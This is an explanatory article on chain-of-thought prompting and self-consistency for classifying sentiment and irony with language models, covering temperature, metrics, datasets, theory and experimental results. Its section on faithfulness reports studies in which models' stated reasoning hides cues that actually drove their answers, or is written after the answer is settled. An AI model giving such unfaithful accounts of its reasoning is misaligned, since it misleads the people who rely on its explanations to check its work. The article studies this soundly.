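# Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency for text classification: how they work and when they help

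## Text classification with a language model

Text classification assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a review, or ironic or sincere for a tweet. The older way to automate it was to train a separate program for each task on thousands of labelled examples. A large language model (LLM), which has learned to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing, can classify text without this task-specific training. The user describes the categories in plain words and adds the text, and the model returns a label.

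The wording of that request, or prompt, affects how often the label is right. Chain-of-thought prompting (CoT) gets the model to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning for the same text and returns the most common answer. Both take more computation than asking for the label alone because the model writes more, so anyone who labels text at scale needs to know whether the extra writing improves accuracy.

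Google researchers introduced both methods in 2022 for reasoning problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put worked solutions into prompts for arithmetic word problems, commonsense questions and small symbolic puzzles, such as whether a coin is still heads up after some people have flipped it and others have not. Two months later, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) added the vote and tested it on the same kinds of problem. Voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. Unlike a maths question, which has steps that lead to one checkable answer, a one-line film review may have no steps at all. Wei and colleagues claimed only that their method was potentially applicable,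 "at least in principle", to any task that people can solve through language.

### Tokens and temperature

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Each new token therefore depends on all the text before it, including what the model has written, so reasoning written before a label can influence that label.

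Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a four-token vocabulary. After the words "So long and thanks for", the model assigns scores of 1.2 to "all", 0.9 to "the", 0.1 to "your" and −0.5 to "that". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, which gives 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same model and prompt always produce the same text. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" is chosen about a third of the time.

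Temperature, written τ, controls how random that draw is. The software divides every score *u* by τ before applying softmax:

p(token *i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 44% to 59%, and at 0.1 it reaches 95%, which is close to greedy decoding. At τ = 10 the four tokens have almost equal probabilities, between 23% and 27%.

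Temperature affects how often a model outputs each label. Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 70% and "positive" 30% at τ = 1. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert, 2026) used a temperature of 0.2, at which this model would output "negative" in almost 99 runs out of 100. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026), a comparison of reasoning strategies for classification, used 0.9, at which it would output "negative" in about 72. Low temperature makes the output more repeatable without changing the model's underlying probabilities, so getting the same label ten times in a row at 0.2 is little evidence that the label is correct.

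### Getting a label out

The simplest way to get a label is to let the model generate text and then search that text for the label. This works only if the format is predictable, so Guo and colleagues instruct the model to output exactly one label from the list and to put it after the word "Answer:", where a script can find it.

The alternative is to compare the labels' probabilities directly. Jurafsky and Martin end a prompt with "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The more probable word becomes the label. If a label has several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the label's earlier tokens.

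Label probabilities carry more information than the label alone. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a since-archived programming guide, GPT-4o-mini classifies a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, giving "Art" a probability of 97% and "Sports" a little over 1%. A newspaper could automatically accept labels whose probability is above some threshold and send the rest to an editor.

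That arrangement is only as good as the probabilities, which can be misleading. In an example from the guide, OpenAI asks GPT-4o whether an article on Ada Lovelace has enough information to answer each of two questions, both of which the article covers only in part. The model outputs "False" for one and "True" for the other, each with a probability above 99%. OpenAI concludes that the probability measures the model's certainty and does not show that the classification is correct.

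### The same review under different prompts

Take a review with no openly negative word in it: "Two hours long, and I checked my watch every ten minutes." Direct prompting asks for the label alone:

```
Classify the review as positive or negative. Give only the label.

Review: Two hours long, and I checked my watch every ten minutes.
Label:
```

This prompt is zero-shot, meaning that it contains no solved examples. A few-shot prompt contains a handful. The version below is still direct prompting, since the model writes no reasoning:

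```
Classify the review as positive or negative. Give only the label.

Review: A warm, funny film with a perfect ending.
Label: positive

Review: The plot makes no sense and the jokes fall flat.
Label: negative

Review: Two hours long, and I checked my watch every ten minutes.
Label:
```

For chain-of-thought prompting, the solved example includes the reasoning that leads to its label:

```
Classify the review as positive or negative. Reason first, then label.

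Review: All the good jokes were in the trailer.
Reasoning: If the trailer had all the good jokes, the film adds
none of its own. The writer is complaining.
Label: negative

Review: Two hours long, and I checked my watch every ten minutes.
Reasoning:
```

The model might write that people check their watches when they are bored, and then give the label "negative". Zero-shot CoT replaces the solved example with an instruction. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) introduced the best-known wording, "Let's think step by step". Its tests, too, were on arithmetic, symbolic and logical problems.

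Self-consistency runs a chain-of-thought prompt several times at a temperature above zero and returns the most common label. Each run produces a reasoning path, which consists of the reasoning and its answer. If four out of five paths end in "negative", the method returns "negative" with a vote share of 80%. Greedy decoding would not help here because it would produce the same path every time.

The solved examples in a prompt can affect accuracy on their own. According to Jurafsky and Martin, they mainly convey the task and the output format, and even examples with wrong answers can improve a system. Their order can also matter a great deal. Wei and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that reordering the examples raised GPT-3's accuracy on a film-review dataset from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models may not be as sensitive to order. But if a study adds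 reasoning and changes the examples at the same time, its results don't show which change affected accuracy.

### Scoring the labels

Researchers score a classifier by comparing its labels with those people have already assigned to the same texts. Suppose 500 of 1,000 tweets are ironic. A model labels 965 of the tweets as ironic, including 495 of the 500 ironic ones.

| | Labelled ironic | Labelled not ironic | Total |
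|---|---|---|---|
| Ironic | 495 | 5 | 500 |
| Not ironic | 470 | 30 | 500 |

Accuracy is the fraction of all labels that are correct, which is (495 + 30) / 1,000, or 52.5%. Recall is the fraction of the texts in a class that the model labels correctly, which is 495 / 500 (0.99) for irony and 30 / 500 (0.06) for non-irony. Precision is the fraction of the texts the model assigns to a class that belong to it, which is 495 / 965 (0.51) for irony and 30 / 35 (0.86) for non-irony.

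F1 for a class is the harmonic mean of its precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two, so high recall alone does not give a class a high F1. Here F1 is about 0.68 for irony and 0.11 for non-irony. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the classes, about 0.39. Weighted F1 weights each class's F1 by the size of the class, and it is also about 0.39 here because both classes have 500 members.

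The model in this example has label skew, meaning it gives one label much more often than that label is correct. Recall for irony alone would make the model look very good. Its accuracy is slightly better than guessing, but its macro F1 is 0.39, well below the score of about 0.50 that a coin toss would get on these tweets. A new prompt could therefore raise macro F1 to 0.50 just by making the model use the neglected label more often, without making it any better at telling irony from sincerity. The quickest way to check for this is to look at recall for each class.

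Skew is harder to see when the classes differ in size. If the two recalls stay at 0.99 and 0.06 but 900 of the 1,000 tweets are ironic, accuracy rises to 89.7% and weighted F1 to 0.86, although the model still misses 94 of the 100 sincere tweets. Macro F1 reflects the problem better, at 0.52. A textbook appendix, *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, gives a more extreme example, in which a company searches a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate and finds none of them. Accuracy and weighted F1 suit a user who cares about the total number of errors, but a user looking for a rare class needs recall and precision on that class.

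The numbers in the irony example are close to those from a real case. Schmitt and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, a plain zero-shot prompt for irony and measured a recall of 0.99 for ironic tweets and 0.06 for non-ironic ones. Weighted F1 was 0.41 with this prompt and 0.60 with chain-of-thought prompting. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "up to 46%".

That 46% is a relative gain, calculated by dividing the increase of 0.19 by the starting value of 0.41. In percentage points, the gain is 19. The same increase in points gives a larger relative gain when the starting score is lower, so relative gains make methods look better when researchers test them against a weak baseline. Guo and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting improved the macro F1 of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, by 65.67% on a sarcasm dataset. The score rose from 28.55 to 47.30,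 which is also about 19 points. Two nearly equal improvements are therefore reported as 46% and 66%. Percentage points are safer for comparing studies, provided that the starting score is also given.

### The datasets and their labels

Most of the evidence on using chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency to classify sentiment, emotion and irony comes from a few public datasets. SemEval, which appears twice below, is a series of language-processing competitions.

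| Dataset | Texts and categories | Size | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentences and phrases from film reviews; positive or negative | 67,349 training items, 872 for validation | Three annotators per phrase |
| SB10k | German tweets; positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unknown | 9,783 | Three annotators per tweet |
| SemEval-2014 aspects | Restaurant and laptop reviews; sentiment towards one feature, such as price or battery life | About 7,700 sentences | Human annotators |
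| SemEval-2018 irony | English tweets; ironic or not | 3,834 for training, 784 for testing | Three independent annotators |
| iSarcasmEval | Tweets; sarcastic or not | 1,400 for testing | The authors of the tweets |
| IMDB | Full-length film reviews; positive or negative | 50,000 | The reviewer's own star rating |
| GoEmotions | Reddit comments; 27 emotions and neutral | About 58,000 | At least three raters per comment |
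| Financial PhraseBank | Sentences from financial news; positive, negative or neutral | About 4,800 | Five to eight annotators with a background in finance per sentence |

Two studies that name the same dataset may have tested different texts. Schmitt and colleagues drew 1,000 items at random from each of their four datasets and describe the SemEval-2018 set as 3,000 tweets. Guo and colleagues used the 784 tweets in its test set. They scored models on the 872 validation sentences of SST-2 because the official test labels are not public. Small differences between the two papers' scores could come from the sample alone.

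In six of the eight datasets, the labels are readers' judgments of the text. A model that scores 90% on SST-2 agrees with the annotators on 90% of the sentences, and some of the disagreements will be over sentences that reasonable readers judge differently. IMDB's labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings, but a long review usually contains plenty of evidence for its rating.

iSarcasmEval is a harder case. Its labels record what the author of each tweet meant, and Guo and colleagues regard them as highly reliable for that reason. They are reliable about intention. The model, however, sees only the tweet, and a sarcastic remark that depends on the author's mood or on an earlier conversation may leave no trace in the words. A human reader would miss such a tweet as well, and no amount of written reasoning can recover information that the text does not contain. Scores on iSarcasmEval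 and on SemEval-2018 therefore measure different abilities, even though papers often group the two together as tests of irony or sarcasm.

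## Why writing out reasoning can change the label

### A fixed number of layers

Most language models today are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers. At each token, a layer's attention step gathers information from that token and the ones before it, and a small feed-forward network then transforms that information. The next layer works on the result. After the last layer, the model converts the result at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

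Developers set the number of layers when they design the model. A model with 80 layers puts every token through all 80, whether the question is trivial or hard. A longer text gives the model more tokens to process in parallel, but no more layers. The fixed number of layers limits serial computation, in which each operation needs the result of the one before.

Without written steps, the number of layers in a model caps the number of serial operations it can perform. Writing out steps raises this cap in proportion to the number of tokens written, because the model processes each new token from the first layer upwards, so all the layers can work again on whatever the token records. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. The tokens also act as memory,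 because the model can use attention to look up a number it has already written instead of working it out again.

A shop has 40 lamps, sells half of them, breaks two, and divides the rest equally among three shelves. To find the number of lamps on each shelf with direct prompting, the model has to work out 20, 18 and 6 in the single pass that produces the answer. With chain-of-thought prompting, it can write "20" and then "18", so the last pass only has to divide 18 by 3.

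A large model has enough layers for three small operations, so in principle it could do this sum without writing anything, but training may not have taught it to. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM 540B on word problems. It scored 94.1% on problems that need one operation, with or without chain-of-thought prompting. On problems that need several operations, chain-of-thought prompting raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

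The review "Two hours long, and I checked my watch every ten minutes" is much more like the one-operation problems. The model only has to infer that people check their watches when they are bored, and a large model has been trained on enough text to do that in one pass. A longer review may contain a dozen favourable and unfavourable remarks, but the model can assess them in parallel and add up the results, because assessing one remark doesn't depend on the result for another.

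Some labelling tasks involve tracking a sequence of events. For example, a delivery company might want to label complaints by who had the parcel when it went missing, and an email exchange might describe six handovers. Each handover changes the answer, so a running record of the current holder could help.

### What the theorems prove

Several theorems make the argument about layers precise. They use circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the size and depth of the logic circuits that solve them. The most relevant class, TC⁰, contains the problems that circuits can solve with a reasonable number of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates and a depth that doesn't grow with the input. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought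 inside TC⁰.

They can still do a lot. TC⁰ includes multiplying, dividing and sorting whole numbers, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes. It also includes counting votes. Once the model has assessed each remark in a review, deciding whether more are favourable than unfavourable is a majority vote, so the theory gives no reason to expect that this decision requires written steps.

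Other problems appear to lie outside the class. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, using whole numbers modulo a prime. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer them directly at every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the input. But a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can solve arithmetic expressions of any length if it writes out the derivation. The impossibility result depends on an unproved but widely believed conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which means roughly that some problems need circuits whose depth grows with the input.

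The problems a transformer can solve also depend on how many steps it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that the steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and tracks which of a fixed set of states it is in. If the number grows as a polynomial in the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

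Li and colleagues proved a similar result by construction. Their transformer writes one token for each gate of a circuit, recording the gate's output so that later steps can look it up. To check the prediction, they also trained small transformers. One task was to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects, each acting on the result of the previous ones. The models learned this task when they wrote out the steps, but otherwise their accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the level expected from guessing. Addition modulo 7, which a transformer can do in parallel, depended much less on written steps.

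These results concern what some transformer could compute if its parameters had the right values. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their positive results do not imply that a model can learn to use the steps effectively. The impossibility results apply to inputs of growing length, but tweets are short. None of the theorems covers sentiment or irony, which have no formal definition of the correct label. The theory explains why written steps can be necessary for long calculations. For short texts, it shows only that they might help, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

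### Adding up the possible reasoning

Reasoning can also change a label without any need for extra layers, because the model chooses the label after reading its own reasoning. Let *r* stand for one complete piece of reasoning text. The probability of a label under chain-of-thought prompting is then

p(label | text) = Σᵣ p(*r* | text) × p(label | text, *r*)

where the sum runs over every piece of reasoning the model could write. A paper on training models to be consistent, *Position* (2026), describes the same two stages: the model draws a chain of thought given the prompt, and then an answer given the prompt and the chain.

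The first factor, p(*r* | text), is the probability that the model writes that reasoning. It depends on the instructions, any solved examples, and what the model has learned about how people explain such judgments. The second factor is the probability of the label once the reasoning is part of the context.

Suppose the model writes one of two kinds of reasoning for the review about the watch. In 70% of cases it notes that the viewer was bored, and "negative" has a probability of 95%. In the other 30% it treats the sentence as a neutral comment on the film's length, and "negative" has a probability of 40%. The overall probability of "negative" is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 78.5%. If a better prompt raises the share of the first kind to 90%, the overall probability rises to 89.5%, even though the probability of "negative" after each kind of reasoning is unchanged.

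Direct prompting skips the sum and gets its probability from a single pass. That probability may be higher or lower than 78.5%, so the two methods can give different labels for the same text even when the model interprets every word correctly. A single chain-of-thought answer is based on only one *r*. Nobody can list every possible piece of reasoning, but sampling several and counting their labels gives an estimate of the sum.

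If the second factor in the formula is the same for every *r*, the reasoning has no effect on the label, however sensible it looks. The factor comes out of the sum, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

### Taking the method apart

Chain-of-thought prompting adds information to the prompt and makes the model produce more tokens and state intermediate results before its answer. To find out which of these changes matters, Wei and colleagues tested three variants of their few-shot prompt in ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method.

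In the first, the solved examples contained only an equation before the answer. In the second, a row of dots replaced the reasoning, one for each character in the equation, so that the model produced extra tokens with no content. In the third, the examples gave the answer before the reasoning. The prompt still contained the same explanations, but the model could not use its own reasoning to reach the answer, because each token depends only on the tokens before it.

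The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of LaMDA 137B, a Google model from before 2023, on three tasks. Two of them, the coin-flip puzzle and a sports task, have only two possible answers. In the sports task, the model judges whether a sentence is plausible, such as one in which the soccer player João Moutinho catches a pass in an American football game.

| Prompt | GSM8K (maths) | Sports plausibility | Coin flip |
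|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.5 | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Chain of thought | 14.3 | 85.8 | 99.6 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Dots | 6.4 | 61.6 | 50.7 |
| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1 | 63.0 | 50.2 |

Accuracy stayed close to that of direct prompting on all three tasks when the model wrote dots instead of reasoning, or gave its reasoning after the answer. Neither extra tokens nor better explanations in the prompt can therefore account for the gains. The remaining explanation is the intermediate results that the model writes before it answers. Writing only an equation before the answer did not help on GSM8K, where translating the story into an equation is the hard part. On ASDiv, a set of simpler word problems, it raised accuracy from 40.1% to 45.9%, almost as much as full reasoning did (46.6%).

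The sports result is the most relevant to text classification because the task is to give a sentence one of two labels, with no arithmetic. Reasoning improved the result by 26 points. The reasoning in the examples names the athlete's sport, then the event's sport, and compares them. The sentence states neither fact, and the label depends on whether they match. Classifying a review that openly praises or criticises a film doesn't require comparing unstated facts, but a sarcastic review might require the reader to compare what the writer says with what usually happens.

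The theory explains the results for dots. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it cannot carry a result back to the first layer. But dots do give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, and recent models can use them. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) placed dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer, and found that very large models do hidden multi-step reasoning at those positions. The researchers could recover intermediate values from the models' internal states there. The 2022 ablation is therefore good evidence about LaMDA, but it doesn't show that contentless tokens are useless to large models in general.

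In another experiment, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) gave models solved examples whose reasoning steps were invalid (*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*). The models kept more than 80–90% of the performance they had with correct examples. Performance depended much more on the steps being relevant to the question and in a sensible order.

Errors in the model's own reasoning may still matter. Even when given the invalid examples, the models wrote coherent reasoning about the new question. Like solved examples without reasoning, the invalid examples seem mainly to show what kind of text to write, and the model supplies the content from what it already knows. Zero-shot CoT fits this explanation, since it provides no reasoning to copy.

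### Where the gains are

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, started from 4,642 papers at three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct prompting, with 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from chain-of-thought prompting was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, average performance was 56.8 with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1 without it.

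Sprague and colleagues observe that even that difference of 0.7 points overstates the method's advantage, because reasoning uses more computation than direct prompting. A fair comparison would let direct prompting use as much computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

Published papers differ in their prompts and models, and researchers may be more inclined to publish gains, so Sprague and colleagues ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models current at the time. They found the same pattern. Zero-shot CoT improved on direct prompting by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder problems, but the two scored about the same on datasets of commonsense questions, language understanding and reading comprehension. Adding solved examples to the prompts did little to change which tasks benefited.

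The researchers split the items in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, by whether the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. Items with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from reasoning. On the other items, accuracy was almost the same with and without reasoning.

The equals sign matters only as a marker of calculation. A user cannot always check for it in advance, because it may appear only in the model's output. For questions without mathematics, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that indicated when reasoning would help.

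They also investigated which part of the work benefits. Solving a word problem involves planning (turning the story into a formal specification) and execution (carrying out the operations). The researchers had models write the plan as a Python program, then compared three ways of getting the answer: the model answered immediately, the model worked through the program step by step, or a Python interpreter ran it. On most datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the gain. Working through it made a larger difference, and using the interpreter usually gave even better results.

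A model can describe how it will decide whether a review is positive, but for most reviews, carrying out that plan does not involve a series of steps that the model could lose track of. This is the most direct explanation for the small gains from chain-of-thought prompting outside mathematics and logic.

Some of the exceptions were classification tasks. Reasoning helped on CommitmentBank, where the label records whether a writer is committed to the truth of a statement, and on a dataset of legal arguments. It also helped on the part of MMLU that asks for a joint verdict on two moral scenarios, which requires the model to combine two separate answers. Reasoning may therefore help more when a labelling task combines several judgments under a rule than when it asks for a general impression.

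The results date from 2024 and cover reasoning that a prompt elicits, not the reasoning that developers have since trained into models. They still show that a gain on GSM8K doesn't reliably predict a gain in classifying reviews or tweets.

### How reasoning can lower accuracy

An average gain near zero can hide losses as well as gains. One cause of losses is that a model cannot erase what it has written. If it misreads a sentence in its first step, the misreading stays in the context and influences every later token, including the label. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of being correct, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. All the steps in a ten-step chain would then be correct only about 60% of the time.

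Wei and colleagues found that small early models wrote "fluent but illogical" reasoning and often did worse with it than without it. GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter version solved 13.5% of one-operation word problems when it answered directly and 3.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. In terms of the formula, most of the probability went to bad reasoning, and the answers followed from it. Current models of that size are far better, but writing out reasoning can still lower accuracy on any task that a model reasons about badly.

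More capable models make fewer errors per reasoning step, but they also gain less from each step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) discusses work by Wu and colleagues, who found that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that the best length is shorter for more capable models. They attribute the fall to accumulating errors, which *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes to the limited capacity of attention. On either account, asking for longer reasoning can reduce accuracy. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes reasoning models that write tens or even hundreds of times as much as other models on trivial problems, for a marginal improvement.

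Reasoning can also give too much weight to a minor cue. A model that labels the review "A lovely film, if a little long" in a single pass can give the complaint about length the small weight it deserves. If the model first goes through the evidence point by point, it may write one sentence about the praise and two about the length. The label then depends on a context in which the complaint takes up more space than it did in the review. Similarly, a model that searches a tweet for signs of irony is likely to list some, which may be why some models label too many tweets as ironic.

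The evidence for this second cause is indirect. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, where the literal reading is wrong and the model has to reconsider it. On trick questions about the scope of a phrase and on some physics questions, the first answer was sometimes correct, and further thinking gave the model chances to abandon it. The researchers did not measure how much weight the model gave each cue.

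*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found something similar on questions about what characters in a story believe or intend, where longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers. The length itself seems to cause some of the errors, rather than only reflecting harder questions, because limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem. The models also often started from one of the answer options and looked for a way to justify it. A classification prompt makes the same shortcut possible because it lists the labels before the reasoning starts.

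### Patterns that are hard to put into words

Writing out reasoning can also lower accuracy because some patterns are easier to recognise than to describe. Psychologists have long known that people do some tasks worse when they have to explain themselves. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether chain-of-thought prompting harms language models in the same way on six such tasks.

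One of them is a text classification task with two labels. The researchers generated 100 artificial grammars, each a small set of states with rules for moving between them and producing letters. For each problem, the model saw 15 strings from one grammar and had to decide whether a new string belonged to it. Half of the new strings did, and the researchers made the others by changing one letter of a valid string. There were 4,400 problems, and guessing would score 50%.

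| Model | Direct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 23 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only one of the nine models tested whose accuracy did not fall, and its small gain was not statistically significant. On a sample of 440 problems, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model with built-in reasoning, scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o with direct prompting scored 94.0%. The researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so this comparison between two different models does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

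The result is compatible with the theorems. The grammars are finite-state machines, and Merrill and Sabharwal proved that written steps allow a transformer to simulate any such machine, but their proof builds the machine's rules into the transformer. Here the model had to infer the rules from 15 examples. Stepping through the states helps only if the model has identified them correctly, and a model that writes down the wrong rules will then apply them.

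In a second task, models learned to sort vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each answer. One feature predicted the group for 80% of the vehicles, and each vehicle also had a unique licence plate. The models worked through a list of ten vehicles up to 15 times. With direct prompting, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to get every vehicle right. With reasoning it needed 12.5, and its accuracy levelled off at 80%, the share of vehicles that follow the simple rule. It apparently kept applying that rule even though its context contained the correct answer for every exception. When a prompt explicitly told the models to match licence plates, reasoning no longer hurt their performance.

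Labelled text often resembles the vehicle task. A team may label most messages that mention a refund as billing problems but label some as complaints about staff, for reasons nobody has written down. A model given a few dozen of these messages as examples may follow the team's habits more closely if it does not write out a rule first.

Reasoning also consistently harmed performance on a third task, recognising faces, which are hard to describe precisely. Its effects on the remaining three tasks were mixed. With reasoning, GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% at recognising whether pairs of statements built from one standard dataset contradict each other. People do worse at this when they try to explain the contradiction, but language models are trained on a great deal of formal logic.

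Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which reasoning was likely to fail, so their results do not show how often it fails in general. To check that this choice mattered, they drew 100,000 random samples from the comparisons Sprague and colleagues had collected, and none showed as large an average loss as the six tasks. All the models date from 2024. Strings of letters are also an extreme case because they have no meaning to reason about, whereas people can usually say why a review seems negative.

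### Whether the stated reasons produced the label

A model that writes "The viewer was bored, so the review is negative" appears to have explained its label. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition by Jacovi and Goldberg quoted in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, even if it is correct about why the review is negative, because it may have played no part in the model's choice.

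*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning by how information gets from the prompt to the answer. In faithful reasoning, it passes through the written reasoning, whereas in unfaithful reasoning some of it goes directly from the prompt to the answer. Attention makes this direct route possible because the model can still attend to the original text, as well as its reasoning, when it writes the label.

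Experiments with hints show that models do take the shortcut. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested wrong answer or reordered multiple-choice options. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that these features changed the models' answers but were not reflected in the stated reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that found the same weakness in models with built-in reasoning, which acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. In a classification prompt, the order of the labels or the label of the last solved example could similarly influence the model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

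*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that how much the reasoning affected what followed depended on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. If a model can label a short review correctly in one pass, its written reasoning is more likely to be performative than its reasoning in a long calculation.

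A user can test this on individual texts. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes replacing a statement in the reasoning with its negation. If "The viewer was bored" becomes "The viewer was not bored" and the label is still "negative", that statement did not produce the label. *Position* describes a test that changes the input instead. If the watch is the decisive detail in the reasoning, the user can rewrite that part of the review and see whether the label changes as the reasoning implies.

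Even a faithful explanation does not guarantee a correct label. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between its measures of faithfulness and whether answers were correct. It did find that models tended to be less certain of an answer when it depended on steps whose meaning did not support it, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across datasets and models.

A correct label does not show that the reasoning was sound. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in nearly all of them, since it is hard to arrive at the right number by accident. They found that wrong reasoning led to the right answer much more often on tasks with only two possible answers.

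## Writing the reasoning prompt

### An instruction or solved examples

To get a model to reason before it gives a label, a user can add an instruction or include solved examples in the prompt. Kojima et al. tested both methods on a set of multi-step word problems with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. Eight examples with written reasoning raised it to 93.0%, compared with 33.8% for eight examples without reasoning. Performance dropped when the examples posed a different type of question from the task.

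With stronger models, worked examples have lost most of their advantage, at least in maths. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that they did not improve the reasoning of recent strong models, which tend to ignore the reasoning in the examples. The examples mainly helped these models follow the expected output format, though they may still help weaker models.

In labelling, unlike maths, the correct answer can depend on a team's own conventions, which examples can show. *Text Classification via Large Language Models* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested text-davinci-003, a model from 2022, on SST-2 film reviews. Adding 16 randomly chosen examples raised accuracy from 92.1% to 94.6% with chain-of-thought prompting, and from 91.6% to 92.4% with direct prompting. With a current model, it makes sense to start with the instruction alone and add examples where the labels follow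 rules the model could not guess.

### Choosing the examples

The labels on a prompt's examples can bias the model's answers. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three known biases: models favour labels that appear often in the prompt, labels on the most recent examples, and words that were common in their training text. A prompt with six ironic tweets out of eight, ending on an ironic one, pushes the model towards "ironic" through the first two biases. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) cites work in which tolerance for skewed examples varied widely across models and tasks.

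An equal number of examples for each label, in mixed order, is a reasonable default. To check whether order still matters, *LLM-as-classifier* (2025) recommends testing prompts that have the same examples in different orders and measuring how consistent the labels are on a fixed test set. For ratings such as one to five stars, *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) separately varies label order, example order and example placement, so that the cause of any change is clear.

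A program can pick the labelled examples that most resemble each new text, instead of using a fixed set. Sun and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a much smaller language model trained on the labelled reviews. Accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting rose from 94.6% with random examples to 95.5%, but RoBERTa on its own scored 96.0%. Because RoBERTa's training groups texts by label, the examples it retrieves will mostly carry the label it would have predicted, so the prompt in effect passes that prediction on to the larger model. A retriever that matches only on meaning has the opposite weakness, because similar texts may have contradictory labels, as *Learn to Select* (2025) points out.

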